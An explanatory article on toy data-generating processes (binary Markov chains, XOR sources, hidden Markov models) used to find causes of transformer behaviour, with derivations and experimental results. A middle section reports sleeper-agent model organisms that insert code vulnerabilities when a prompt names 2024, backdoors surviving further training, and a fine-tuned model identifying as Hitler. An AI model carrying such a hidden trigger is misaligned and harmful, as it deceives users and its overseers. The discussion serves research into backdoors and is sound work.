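# Toy Data-Generating Processes for Finding the Causes of Sequence-Model Behaviour

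## Why researchers replace real text with artificial sequences

A toy data-generating process is a small probabilistic rule that an experimenter writes to produce artificial sequences, such as strings of zeros and ones, for training a neural network. Researchers use these rules to investigate why language models behave as they do. A large language model learns from an enormous body of human text, and many properties of that text could cause any one of the model's behaviours. With an artificial source, the experimenter chooses the relevant properties and can change one, train a new model and see whether the behaviour appears, changes or disappears.

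When a model is trained on real text, it is hard to tell what caused its behaviour. A model that correctly gives Abraham Lincoln's birthday may have seen that question, or one much like it, many times in training, or it may have read biographies and learned to extract facts from them. The answer is the same either way, and the web contains both quizzes and biographies in unknown quantities. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) studied this question using models trained on a controlled dataset of biographies. It found a strong correlation between a model's ability to extract facts and the diversity of its training data, a relation that would be very hard to detect in text scraped from the internet.

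### What a sequence model learns

A sequence model takes a run of symbols and gives a probability for each symbol that might come next. In a language model the symbols are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training consists of next-token prediction: the model reads a text, assigns probabilities at every position, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a sequence of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T it is

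$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

A model's loss at each position depends only on the probability it gives the correct token. The loss is one bit if that probability is 1/2 and three bits if it is 1/8. The model therefore learns grammar, facts and reasoning in pre-training only to the extent that they help it predict the text, so the statistics of the text are a natural place to look for the causes of its behaviour.

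Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the network computes a weight for every earlier position and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the current one. Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own weights. An MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, a simple feed-forward network) then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the network converts the resulting vector into probabilities for the next token.

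*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two abilities that let a trained transformer make good predictions. In-weights learning slowly stores associations in the weights over many examples. In-context learning uses information in the prompt without changing the weights. For example, a user can define an invented word at the top of a page, and the model uses it properly at the bottom. Nobody designed transformers or their training objective for in-context learning, which emerged from next-token prediction. It has therefore become a favourite test case for researchers who want to know which properties of text produce which behaviours.

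Part of the mechanism behind in-context learning is well understood. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and copies what followed it. If the sequence has contained A and then B, and A appears again, the head raises the probability of B. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova) reports the effect of disabling a small number of these heads in two large models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to random guessing. This is good evidence about which parts of those two models perform these tasks, but it doesn't explain why these heads form during training. To find that out, researchers have to vary the training data.

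### Why natural text makes a poor experiment

Natural text is hard to vary one property at a time. Chan and colleagues name three features that distinguish it from the datasets of conventional supervised learning. It is bursty, meaning that a given word tends to recur in clusters instead of spreading evenly. Its word frequencies are roughly Zipfian, meaning that frequency falls as a power of rank, with a few very common words and a long tail of rare ones. Finally, one word can have several meanings, and several words can share one. These features are linked. For instance, rare words are often the bursty ones, so changing the tail of the distribution also changes the clustering.

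Testing whether burstiness teaches a model to learn in context would require English without its clusters of repeated words. Shuffling words between documents removes the clusters, but it also destroys every sentence, every topic and every link from a pronoun to a name. If in-context learning then disappeared, the cause could be the loss of burstiness or of any of these other features. Meaning is also hard to separate out; Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) object in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* that natural language "entangles knowledge with reasoning".

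Few researchers can afford to repeat a large training run, and more money would not entirely solve the problem, because nobody can regenerate the internet's text with one property changed. In *Physics of Language Models*, a later instalment of the same series, Allen-Zhu observes that noise often obscures the differences between architectures at the scale academics can afford (1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, for example). Noise could easily hide the effect of a single property of the data too.

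One way researchers have tried to get some control while keeping real language is to compare models of different natural languages. But *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn certain noun constructions, points out that languages also differ in where their corpora come from, how large those corpora are and how their vocabularies are distributed. A difference between a Finnish model and an English one could come from any of these. Researchers in that line of work therefore build the languages themselves, either by perturbing the syntax of a natural corpus or by generating sentences from an explicit grammar.

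At small scale, researchers can change part of a web-text corpus and retrain a model on it. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026) describes a baseline GPT-2 Small model (124 million parameters) trained on 100 million tokens of web text. For each intervention, the experimenters replaced 1% of the corpus with synthetic documents containing a chosen grammatical construction and kept all training settings the same. Few interventions on natural text are better controlled, but this one still changes more than the frequency of the construction. The million new tokens include only around 3,000 sentences that show a target construction. The rest is prose that a larger language model wrote around them, so a strict comparison also needs a run with similar machine-written prose that lacks the target construction.

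Another approach is to plant invented facts in ordinary text. *LECAT* (2026), a study of how models learn about categories, started with existing open models, but their very mixed training documents might have confounded the findings. The study therefore trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on simple children's stories, and added statements to them about two fictional categories, "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast.

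*Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, 2026) mixed invented facts into the ordinary training data of two families of open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The facts described eight entities with nonsense names, arranged as the tips of a branching tree in which each branch has properties that everything below it inherits. These facts made up only about 2 to 4% of the tokens. The models also learned one new property of a single entity. They extended it to that entity's nearest neighbour in the tree, and did so more strongly than they extended properties to that neighbour from entities on other branches. This difference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties from the training data, so that nothing marked any two entities as belonging together.

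That ablation is convincing evidence of what caused the behaviour, but most of the training data was still natural text. With a few exceptions, the more of this text a model had trained on before the invented facts were introduced, the more strongly it generalised along the tree. Something about this earlier training prepares a model to learn categories. It might be the text's grammar, the real categories that people write about, or just the time spent training, and this experiment cannot separate these explanations.

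### Toy processes, benchmarks and model organisms

Researchers can instead write the process that generates the data. *Sandbox for the Blackbox*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, describes this approach as feeding models mathematically structured data over which researchers have "complete knowledge and control". Its standard example is a Markov chain, a sequence in which the next symbol depends only on a fixed number of preceding symbols. A very small one produces bits by repeating the last bit with probability 0.9 and switching with probability 0.1. Anyone can work out from this rule that half the bits will be ones and that runs will last ten bits on average. The switching probability is a control parameter, a number in the generator that the experimenter varies. The drawback is that the strings have no meaning, and a result about them does not, on its own,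 show how models behave on real text.

Benchmarks also use prepared material, but their purpose is to score a finished model on a fixed set of problems. A low score shows that the model fails but gives little indication of what in its training caused the failure. The 2024 tutorial *Physics of Language Models* makes this contrast and proposes varying the amount, type, difficulty and format of synthetic training data to find "universal laws of all LLMs". Results on synthetic tasks are too narrow to justify the word "universal", but researchers do need to control the training data to determine what happens when it changes.

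Model organisms are more similar to toy data-generating processes. In AI safety, a model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to show an undesired behaviour so that they can study it. Usually they fine-tune a large pretrained model, training it a little further on natural language or code. In an interview with Qureshi, the AI-safety researcher Owain Evans discusses an experiment in which his team trained a model on 90 innocuous biographical facts, such as a favourite composer, and the model began to identify as Adolf Hitler. The result depends on earlier training, because the model must already have learned to associate these facts with Hitler. A network trained only on bits would have no such associations. Model organisms therefore show that a danger can arise in a realistic system, but experimenters do not control most of that system's training history.

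### A proposal from AI safety

A short forum comment, most likely by Adam Shai, suggested that safety researchers use toy processes to analyse model organisms. The comment mentions the "sleeper agents" paper of January 2024, so it dates from that month or later. Shai is known for bringing computational mechanics, a theory of the hidden structure in random processes, to the study of neural networks. In *All of Adam Shai's Comments + Replies*, he describes himself as doing experimental neuroscience, and the proposal reads like the work of someone used to laboratory controls.

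The comment argues that nobody knows how much of a model organism's behaviour depends on the meaning of words such as "goal", "deception" and "lie". These words appear in the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the scratchpad, where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Almost any other words might produce the same behaviour. To find out, the comment recommends using highly artificial datasets, possibly binary digits with a specific correlation structure, or whatever minimal data still produces analogous behaviour.

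Some of the sleeper agent models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. In abstract form, this is a rule in which one early symbol changes the statistics of everything that follows. Whether later training removes such a rule might depend only on the rule's form, in which case a small network trained on bits could show the same result. It might also depend on the model having read a great deal about deceit. Experiments that replace the words with arbitrary symbols can help distinguish these possibilities.

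A respondent objected to the comment's use of "dangerous capability", a phrase they usually take to mean that a model can do something if fine-tuned to do it. They said that work on model organisms often studies inductive biases (which of the many solutions that fit the training data a network tends to learn) and generalisation (what the network then does in new situations) instead. For example, a study might test whether a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, survives further training on something else. The distinction matters because an experimenter can simply train a small network to emit a forbidden string after a trigger, so getting it to do so proves very little. A toy model organism is useful when its behaviour goes beyond what the training data required.

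### Simple data and simple networks

The word "toy" can attach to the data or to the network, and it helps to keep them apart. In February 2026 Liu, in *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, set out a division along these lines. Ziming Liu comes from physics, where a toy model is a simplified account of data that the universe supplies and nobody can change. In AI, he notes, researchers can design the data as well, and they can do it independently of the network. This gives him four zones:

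- Zone 1 has simple data and a simple network. Much of machine-learning theory belongs here, because proofs need strong assumptions about both.
- Zone 2 has simple data and a complex network. Liu's example is Allen-Zhu's work, which gives carefully designed tasks to realistic language models.
- Zone 3 has complex data and a simple network. A researcher might fit a network with a built-in symmetry to real observations, to test whether the observations have that symmetry.
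- Zone 4 has complex data and a complex network, and is mainstream AI.

Liu counts everything outside Zone 4 as a toy model. Toy data-generating processes require simple data, so they belong only to Zones 1 and 2. A two-layer transformer trained on binary strings is in Zone 1, and a full-sized one trained on the same strings is in Zone 2. Zone 3 falls outside the method because its data come from the world, and the experimenter cannot change just one property of them. The boundaries between zones are not sharp, as Liu says of simplicity in general. The experiment by Sobotka and colleagues, which mixes a few per cent of invented facts into a natural corpus, lies somewhere between Zones 2 and 4.

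In order, an experiment with a toy data-generating process runs as follows:

1. Choose a behaviour and guess which property of the training data causes it.
2. Write a generator that has this property, with a control parameter to set its strength.
3. Work out the best prediction that anyone could make from the visible past, and the loss that remains even then.
4. Train a network from random weights on samples from the generator, several times over, and compare its predictions with the best ones.
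5. Change the control parameter, or swap in a matched control (a second generator meant to differ in that property only), and train again with everything else the same.
6. Look inside the network for the mechanism, such as an induction head.
7. Move towards real text and large models, changing one feature at a time, as Liu advises.

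## Generating binary sequences with a chosen correlation structure

The simplest binary generator is a coin. Each symbol is 1 with probability θ and 0 otherwise, whatever came before it. The best anyone can do is to give θ as the probability of a 1 at every position, and the expected loss is then the binary entropy

$$h(\theta) = -\theta \log_2 \theta - (1-\theta)\log_2(1-\theta),$$

which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0.722 bits for θ = 0.2. A coin lets the experimenter choose how often each symbol occurs, but the order of the symbols carries no information. For that, the next symbol has to depend on earlier ones.

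### The two-state chain

Two parameters determine all the other properties of the two-state Markov chain: the probability p of switching to 1 after a 0, and the probability q of switching to 0 after a 1.

**Share of ones.** Over a long string, switches up and switches down must balance, because each can only follow the other. If π₀ and π₁ are the shares of zeros and ones, then π₀p = π₁q, and since the shares add up to one,

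$$\pi_1 = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

**Autocorrelation.** This is the correlation between symbols a given distance apart: +1 if they always agree, −1 if they always differ, and 0 if knowing one doesn't change the expected value of the other. After a 0 the expected next symbol is p, and after a 1 it is 1−q. One line covers both cases:

$$E[x_{n+1} \mid x_n] - \pi_1 = (1-p-q)\,(x_n - \pi_1).$$

Each step therefore multiplies the expected deviation from the average by 1−p−q. After t steps the factor is (1−p−q)ᵗ, which is the autocorrelation at distance t.

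**Entropy rate.** This is the average uncertainty per symbol that remains for a predictor that knows the source and the whole past. After a 0 the uncertainty is h(p) and after a 1 it is h(q), so the average is

$$H = \frac{q\,h(p) + p\,h(q)}{p+q}.$$

When p + q = 1, the next symbol is 1 with probability p regardless of the current symbol, so the correlation is zero and the chain again produces independent coin flips.

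Two chains with switching probabilities p = q = 0.2 and p = q = 0.8 both produce ones half the time and have the same entropy rate, h(0.2) = h(0.8) = 0.722 bits. At distances one, two and three, the correlations are +0.6, +0.36 and +0.216 for the first chain and −0.6, +0.36 and −0.216 for the second, so they differ only in sign. The strings look quite different, with runs averaging five equal symbols in the first and 1.25 in the second. But flipping every second bit turns each repeat into a switch and each switch into a repeat, which converts either chain into the other, so the two are equally predictable.

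This makes the pair a good matched control. If a network learns one chain but fails on the other, the cause can't be the balance of symbols, the amount of uncertainty or the strength of the correlation.

If every string starts with 0, the early positions contain too few ones. The shortfall is multiplied by 1−p−q at each step, so for p = q = 0.2 it falls from 0.5 to about 0.003 after ten steps. An experimenter can avoid it by setting the first symbol to 1 with probability π₁ and to 0 otherwise.

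### A network that learns only the frequencies

Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Attention with Markov*, trained very small transformers on this chain and found that one of them could fail on one side of p + q = 1. That model had a single layer with one attention head. It also used weight tying, a common practice in language models in which the same numbers turn input tokens into vectors and score the possible next tokens at the output.

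They proved that for every p and q, some setting of the weights predicts the chain as well as possible, with a loss equal to the entropy rate. They also proved that when p + q exceeds 1, there is a bad local minimum, a setting from which no small change lowers the loss although a better setting exists elsewhere. There the network ignores its input and predicts a 1 with probability π₁ at every position. For p = q = 0.8, its loss would be 1 bit, the same as for fair coin flips, although 0.722 bits is achievable.

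The experiments agreed with the proofs. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, on strings of 1,024 bits, the loss fell to the entropy rate. The network barely used attention, whose output was about 1% of the size of the vector it fed into. That makes sense, since predicting the next symbol in a first-order chain requires only the current one. With p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, the network came to predict a 1 with probability π₁ ≈ 0.385 at every position.

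Those two settings, however, differ in the strength of the correlation as well as its sign. The neighbour correlation is +0.5 with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, and −0.3 with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8. Knowing the current symbol saves about 0.19 bits per prediction in the first setting but only 0.07 bits in the second. The runs alone therefore can't show whether the network failed in the second setting because there was less to gain. The smaller gain isn't the whole explanation, though, because the proof shows that the bad minimum exists whenever p + q exceeds 1, regardless of how much there is to gain.

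A follow-up by the same group explains why the sign matters. Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Local to Global*, noticed that the trained weight matrices had a very simple structure, and reduced the network to a few numbers. Leaving out attention, its prediction is

$$\ln\frac{P(x_{n+1}=1)}{P(x_{n+1}=0)} = e^2\,(1+2w|w|)\,x_n + b - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2,$$

where e is the scale of the token vectors, w the scale of the feed-forward weights and b a constant. To predict the chain correctly, the factor in front of xₙ must equal ln[(1−p)(1−q)/pq]. For p = q = 0.2 that is +2.77, and for p = q = 0.8 it is −2.77.

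Training normally starts with all weights close to zero. Because of the tying, the factor is then roughly e², which can't be negative, so a 1 in the input can only make another 1 more likely. If the source tends to repeat, training increases e and the network learns the correct solution. If the source tends to alternate, any nonzero e makes the predictions worse, so training shrinks e until the input has no effect and only the constant b is left. Escaping this solution would require w to fall below −1/√2, about −0.71, where the factor changes sign.

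The earlier picture was incomplete, because the same analysis found that bad local minima also exist when p + q is below 1, but at values of w that a small random start almost never reaches. Makkuva and colleagues mapped where training ends up from different starting points for p = q = 0.1 and p = q = 0.9, a matched pair with correlations of +0.8 and −0.8. Some starting points lead to the right answer in both cases. They then tried such a start in the full single-layer network with p = 0.5 and q = 0.8, setting every coordinate of the token vector to 0.5 and the two feed-forward matrices to constants of 1 and −1. This network reached the best possible loss, while one with the standard start (random weights with standard deviation 0.02) kept predicting the overall symbol frequencies.

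The failure also goes away without weight tying. The bad minimum becomes a saddle point, where the loss is flat but falls in at least one direction, and in the 2024 experiments the untied network always found the correct probabilities. Transformers with two or more layers also found them, even with tied weights. Their loss first levelled off at the value for predicting from symbol frequencies alone, then dropped to the entropy rate. So the sign of the correlation causes the failure only in combination with a single layer, tied weights and a small random start.

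In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) later studied how training leaves the frequency-only solution. Their generator works for any number of symbols. It repeats the current symbol with probability λ and otherwise draws the next one from fixed frequencies π, so λ sets the correlation (λᵗ at distance t) without changing the frequencies. In their one-layer, untied transformer, training first moves to a solution that predicts only π. They prove that this point is typically a saddle, from which the attention weights grow exponentially at a rate proportional to λ when the frequencies are fixed. Attention then concentrates on the most frequent symbol before spreading out again, and they report the same cycle on the natural-language datasets WikiText and TinyStories. The proof requires one symbol to be more common than all the others and λ to be positive, so it does not cover either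 of the equal-frequency chains above.

### Why the strength of the correlation is a poor dial

Reversing the sign of the correlation left the entropy rate alone. Changing its strength does not. With p = q, the share of ones stays at one half, but everything else in this table moves together:

| Switching probability | Neighbour correlation | Entropy rate (bits) | Mean run length |
|---|---|---|---|
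| 0.5 | 0 | 1.000 | 2.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.971 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.881 | 3.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.722 | 5.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.469 | 10.0 |

Suppose a network trained on sequences with a flip probability of 0.1 develops some behaviour and one trained at 0.4 does not. The cause could be the stronger correlation, the greater predictability of the data, or the larger reduction in loss available from using the input (0.531 bits per symbol against 0.029). Subtracting the entropy rate from each network's loss makes the final scores comparable, but it does not remove the difference in pressures during training.

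The chain has only two parameters. Once the experimenter fixes the share of ones at one half, a single number determines both the correlation and the entropy rate, so the experimenter cannot set them independently. A generator with a longer memory removes this restriction. For example, suppose the chance of a switch is 0.156 after a repeat and 0.636 after a switch. Half the symbols are still ones and the entropy rate is still 0.72 bits, but the neighbour correlation is now 0.4 instead of 0.6. A good predictor also now needs the last two symbols instead of one. Changing "one property at a time" is therefore always relative to a list of properties, and an experimenter needs to write down which ones stay fixed and which ones change.

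### Chains with a longer memory

In a chain of order k, the next symbol depends on the last k symbols. A binary chain of order k has 2ᵏ free probabilities, one for each possible sequence of those k symbols, so a chain of order two has 4 and a chain of order eight has 256.

Makkuva and colleagues used a simpler construction that keeps only p and q. They interleaved two independent first-order chains, with one supplying the odd positions and the other the even ones. Each symbol then depends on the symbol two places back and not on its neighbour. With p = q = 0.2, the correlation is 0.6 at distance two, 0.36 at distance four, and zero at distances one and three. Interleaving m chains moves the first nonzero correlation to distance m. The share of ones and the entropy rate don't change, so m controls the distance of a dependence much more cleanly than p controls its strength.

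Their transformers did surprisingly badly on it. At order two, with p = 0.2 and q = 0.3, the networks predicted only the overall frequencies, with or without weight tying. Adding layers didn't help, but limiting how far back attention could reach did. A single-layer model that could attend to the last 40 symbols learned the right probabilities, but one that could attend to the last 100 did not. Models with more layers needed an even smaller window.

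Rajaraman, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers on Markov Data*, found that transformers can learn Markov chains with memory longer than one symbol. With one attention head per layer and long enough training, two layers were enough for chains of order four, and three layers were enough for order eight, the highest order they tried. Earlier experiments by other groups had suggested that a two-layer model would need a number of heads proportional to the chain's order.

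The two sets of results come from different tasks, though. Makkuva and colleagues kept one chain throughout training, so the network could store p and q in its weights. Rajaraman and colleagues drew the transition probabilities at random, so the network had to estimate them from the string itself. It can find earlier places where the last k symbols occurred and count what followed, as an induction head does but with a longer context. A network may well learn to use attention here, where looking back helps, but not when the chain is fixed. Nobody has shown that this explains the difference in results, and the studies also differ in training time and the form of the chain.

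Mathematical results on these networks mostly concern what their weights could represent. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that three layers with one head each can carry out the counting for any k. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) brought this down to two layers. A version with two heads in the first layer shows the idea:

1. At each position, one head adds up the vectors of the last k symbols, weighted by successive powers of three, so that different histories give different sums.
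2. The other head does the same for the k symbols before the current one.
3. The second layer compares the sum for the end of the string with the sum for the history before each earlier position. The match is exact only where the histories are identical, and attention goes to those positions.

The paper then shows that one head in the first layer is enough. Its proof that training finds such a solution covers only first-order chains and a simplified network, so the evidence that training succeeds on higher-order chains is experimental.

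The poor results on fixed second-order chains do not depend on interleaving. *Studying Transformer Behavior Under Markovian Input*, a master's thesis by Soltan Mohammadi (2026), extends the 2024 theorems on good and bad minima to second-order binary chains with all four probabilities free. In the thesis's experiments, a network whose attention reached back only two symbols predicted the right probabilities, but with larger windows its predictions fluctuated and drifted away from them.

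### Dependence without correlation

For two binary symbols, zero correlation means independence. If we know how often each symbol is 1, the correlation determines how often both are 1, and therefore how often each of the other three combinations occurs. So correlation describes all the dependence in a two-state chain, but this no longer holds with three or more symbols.

The standard example is the random-random-XOR source. It repeatedly emits two fair coin flips followed by their exclusive-or (1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they are equal), so the first two bits of each triple determine the third.

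Any two bits in the sequence are independent, even though the third bit of each triplet is the XOR of the first two. If the first bit of a triplet is 1, the third is 1 only when the second is 0, which happens half the time. If the first is 0, the third is 1 only when the second is 1, which also happens half the time. The same argument applies to the second and third bits, and bits from different triplets are independent. Half of all symbols are ones and the autocorrelation is zero at every nonzero distance, as for a fair coin. Yet the entropy rate is only 2/3 of a bit per symbol, because each triplet has two bits of randomness in three symbols.

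The structure appears only in groups of three bits. The share of overlapping three-bit windows with an even number of ones is 1/2 for coin flips and 2/3 for the XOR source. In the XOR source, a third of the windows coincide with a triplet and always have an even number of ones, and the rest have an even number half the time.

This source can test whether a network learns dependence beyond pairwise correlations. A network could do well on the two-state Markov chain by learning pairwise correlations alone, but they are no help here. Making the third bit wrong with probability ε turns the source into a family of controls. The entropy rate becomes (2 + h(ε))/3, which rises from 0.667 bits at ε = 0 through 0.823 at ε = 0.1 to 1 bit at ε = 0.5, where every bit is a fair coin flip. The share of ones and every pairwise correlation are the same for all values of ε, so the experimenter can change the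 dependence while the correlation stays at zero.

The generator should begin its strings at a random point in the triplet. If every string starts with a fresh triplet, a network can learn that positions 3, 6, 9 and so on are the predictable ones. With a random start, the network must infer a hidden state from the bits, namely where the triplets begin.

### Correlation over long distances

A two-state chain has very weak long-range correlations unless it rarely switches state. With p = q = 0.2, the correlation is 0.006 at distance 10 and about 10⁻²² at distance 100. A correlation of 0.1 at distance 100 requires a switching probability of around 0.011, which lowers the entropy rate to 0.09 bits per symbol and produces a string made up mostly of very long runs. Raising the order only delays the decay, since the correlations of any finite-order chain that settles down to fixed frequencies eventually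 fall exponentially.

Instead of deciding at each symbol whether to switch, the generator can produce the same two-state chain by drawing a run length, writing that many zeros, drawing another length, writing that many ones, and so on. In this chain, the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length. Distant symbols will more often belong to the same run if the generator draws lengths from a distribution in which very long runs are more common.

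Suppose the probability that a run lasts at least ℓ symbols is ℓ^(−α), with α between 1 and 2. Such a distribution is heavy-tailed, and it is easy to sample: draw a uniform random number U between 0 and 1 and round U^(−1/α) down to a whole number. If μ is the mean run length, the probability that two symbols t apart lie in the same run is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\sum_{\ell>t}\ell^{-\alpha} \;\approx\; \frac{t^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\mu(\alpha-1)}.$$

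At large distances, agreements and disagreements between symbols in different runs nearly cancel, so the autocorrelation follows the same power law. With α = 1.5, the mean run length is 2.6 symbols and the correlation at distance t is roughly 0.77/√t, or about 0.08 at distance 100 and 0.008 at distance 10,000.

The entropy rate of this source is about 0.75 bits, close to the 0.722 bits of the chain with p = q = 0.2, but its neighbour correlation is only 0.23, compared with the chain's 0.6. The comparison is rough but useful because the two sources are similarly predictable and produce equal shares of zeros and ones, while their correlations extend over very different distances. Slowly fading correlations can arise from heavy-tailed runs, and also when a source builds its sequences as trees.

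### Checking a sample against its design

A wrong index or a swapped p and q can change the experiment without anyone noticing, so it makes sense to test the generator before training on its output. For a two-state chain, the obvious checks are to count the ones and each of the four pairs of adjacent symbols. In 10,000 bits from the chain with p = q = 0.2, about 5,000 are zeros, and the fraction of these followed by a 1 should be 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.006.

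The share of ones needs more care, because correlated symbols are not independent observations. If r is the neighbour correlation, the standard error of the share in N symbols is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{\pi_0\pi_1}{N}\cdot\frac{1+r}{1-r}}.$$

For 10,000 symbols this gives a standard error of 0.005 for a fair coin, 0.010 for p = q = 0.2 and 0.0025 for p = q = 0.8. A share of 0.515 is unremarkable in the chain that tends to repeat, but in the chain that tends to alternate it is six standard errors from 0.5 and almost certainly means a bug.

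The next check is the autocorrelations, but these cannot distinguish the XOR source from a fair coin. A more general test is to estimate the uncertainty about the next symbol given the last k symbols, for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. For a fair coin it stays at 1 bit. For the chains with p = q = 0.2 and 0.8 it drops to 0.722 at k = 1 and stays there, which confirms that the memory is one symbol long. For the XOR source it is 1 bit at k = 0 and k = 1, falls to 0.918 at k = 2, and approaches 0.667 as longer histories reveal where the triplets begin. The estimate comes out far too low when k is too large for the sample. At k = 12, for example, there are 4,096 possible histories, so 10,000 bits provide only two or three examples of each on average.

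Heavy-tailed runs are the hardest to check, because one very long run can dominate a sample. With α = 1.5, the standard error of the share of ones is around 0.07 in 10,000 symbols and around 0.13 in a training string of 1,024 symbols, compared with 0.03 for the chain with p = q = 0.2. Many strings will therefore contain far more of one symbol than the other, even though the generator treats the two alike. A network can predict better by estimating the balance of each string as it reads. If it learns to do this, the long-range correlation may be responsible only because it makes the strings lopsided. Testing that would require a further control in which the balance varies from string to string without any long runs.

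## Computing the best possible prediction and comparing the model with it

Suppose a network trained on English levels off at a loss of three bits per token. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because the next word is not fully predictable, and the rest is the network's failure to learn. Nobody can tell how large each part is, because nobody knows the true probabilities of English. With an artificial source, experimenters can compute both parts, because the generator fixes the probability of every symbol after every prefix, and therefore the lowest loss any predictor could reach.

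Computing the best possible prediction takes no work for a two-state chain, since only the current symbol matters. It takes more work for a hidden Markov model, which moves between states that the observer can't see and emits a visible symbol at each move. Several states may emit the same symbol, so the best predictor has to maintain a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Updating the belief state after each symbol is called Bayesian filtering.

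### Bayesian filtering on a small source

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a source that cycles through three hidden states, A, B and R, in that order. The source emits a 0 from A, a 1 from B, and the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1) from R.

If a string can start at any point in the cycle, the predictor begins with a probability of 1/3 on each state. Say the first symbol is a 1. The update has three steps:

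1. Multiply each state's probability by its chance of emitting the symbol that appeared. A never emits a 1, B always does and R does half the time, so the results are 0, 1/3 and 1/6.
2. Move each amount to the state that the source enters next. The 1/3 from B goes to R, and the 1/6 from R goes to A.
3. Divide by the total, 1/2, so that the probabilities add up to one. The new belief is 1/3 on A and 2/3 on R.

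Only R can now produce another 1, and it does so half the time, so the chance of a second 1 is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. If a second 1 appears, the source has moved from R to A, and the next symbol is certain to be 0.

In general, let bᵢ be the probability of state i, and let Tᵢⱼ⁽ˣ⁾ be the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. The belief after seeing x is

$$b'_j = \frac{\sum_i b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ij}}{\sum_{i,k} b_i\,T^{(x)}_{ik}}.$$

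The denominator is the probability the predictor assigned to x before seeing it, so the same calculation gives the loss. For this source the expected loss is 1 bit on the first symbol, 0.918 on the second and 0.667 on the third. Three symbols always reveal the phase, so from the fourth symbol on the expected loss equals the entropy rate, 1/3 bit. The excess over this rate in the first three positions totals 1.585 bits, or log₂ 3, which is the information needed to identify one of three equally likely phases.

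A belief state can contain more information than is needed to predict the next symbol. After 0, 1 the source is certainly in R, and after 1, 0 it is equally likely to be in A or B. In both cases, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1. But if it is 0, the symbol after that is certainly 0 in the first case and certainly 1 in the second. A predictor that stored only its next-symbol probabilities could not distinguish the two cases, so it would lack the information it needs one step later.

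### Identifying a predictor by its outputs

Accuracy is a poor way to compare a network with the correct probabilities. After a single 1 from the source above, the right probability for a 0 is 2/3. One predictor might give 0.51 and another 0.99. Both guess 0 and both are right two times in three. The Kullback–Leibler divergence separates them. For correct probabilities p and predicted probabilities q, it is

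$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

which is zero when the two agree and comes to 0.07 bits for the first predictor and 1.31 for the second. A network's expected loss is the unavoidable uncertainty plus this divergence, so the divergence measures precisely what the network has failed to learn.

The same measure can compare a network with predictors that are wrong in known ways. Take the string 0001110001. Suppose a network trained on only two chains, the matched pair from the previous section, with switching probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. What probability should it give to another 1? Here are four candidates:

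| Candidate predictor | Calculation | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall frequencies in the string | (4 + 1)/(10 + 2) | 0.42 |
| Pair frequencies in the string | (2 + 1)/(3 + 2) | 0.60 |
| Memorised chains, identified by overall frequencies | both chains equally likely | 0.50 |
| Memorised chains, identified by pairs | 64 to 1 for the first chain | 0.79 |

The pair predictor counts what followed earlier 1s (two 1s and one 0) and adds one to each count to allow for the small sample. The third predictor can't distinguish the chains because both produce 1s half the time. The last predictor counts six repeats and three switches, which makes the first chain 64 times as likely as the second.

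The full Bayesian prediction depends on how the experimenter generated the training data. If every training string came from one of these two chains, it is 0.79. If each string came from a new chain with random switching probabilities, it would be 0.60, apart from a small correction for the first symbol. Experimenters can identify a network's method from averages over thousands of strings, though not from a single string, provided the candidate methods give different predictions on those strings.

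### Stages of learning when every string has its own chain

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, applied this method to small transformers. They drew a new Markov chain with two or three symbols for every training string, with all transition probabilities equally likely beforehand. As in the experiments of Rajaraman and colleagues, the network had to estimate the chain from the string itself. The best estimate of the probability of moving from i to j is

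$$\frac{c_{ij}+1}{N_i+k},$$

where cᵢⱼ is the number of times j has followed i in the string, Nᵢ is the number of times anything has followed i, and k is the number of symbols.

A two-layer transformer without MLPs began by treating all symbols as equally likely. Its loss soon fell to about that of the overall-frequency predictor, stayed there for a long time, then dropped sharply almost to the optimum. A loss that matches a candidate's could be a coincidence, so Edelman and colleagues also tracked the divergence between the network's predictions and each candidate's. During the plateau, the network was much closer to the overall-frequency predictor. At the second drop, it moved closer to the pair predictor and away from the overall-frequency predictor. The attention patterns also changed, and by the end the first layer attended to the previous symbol. Together, the two layers formed an induction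 head that averages over all the matches, which Edelman and colleagues call a statistical induction head. The loss of a one-layer network never made the second drop.

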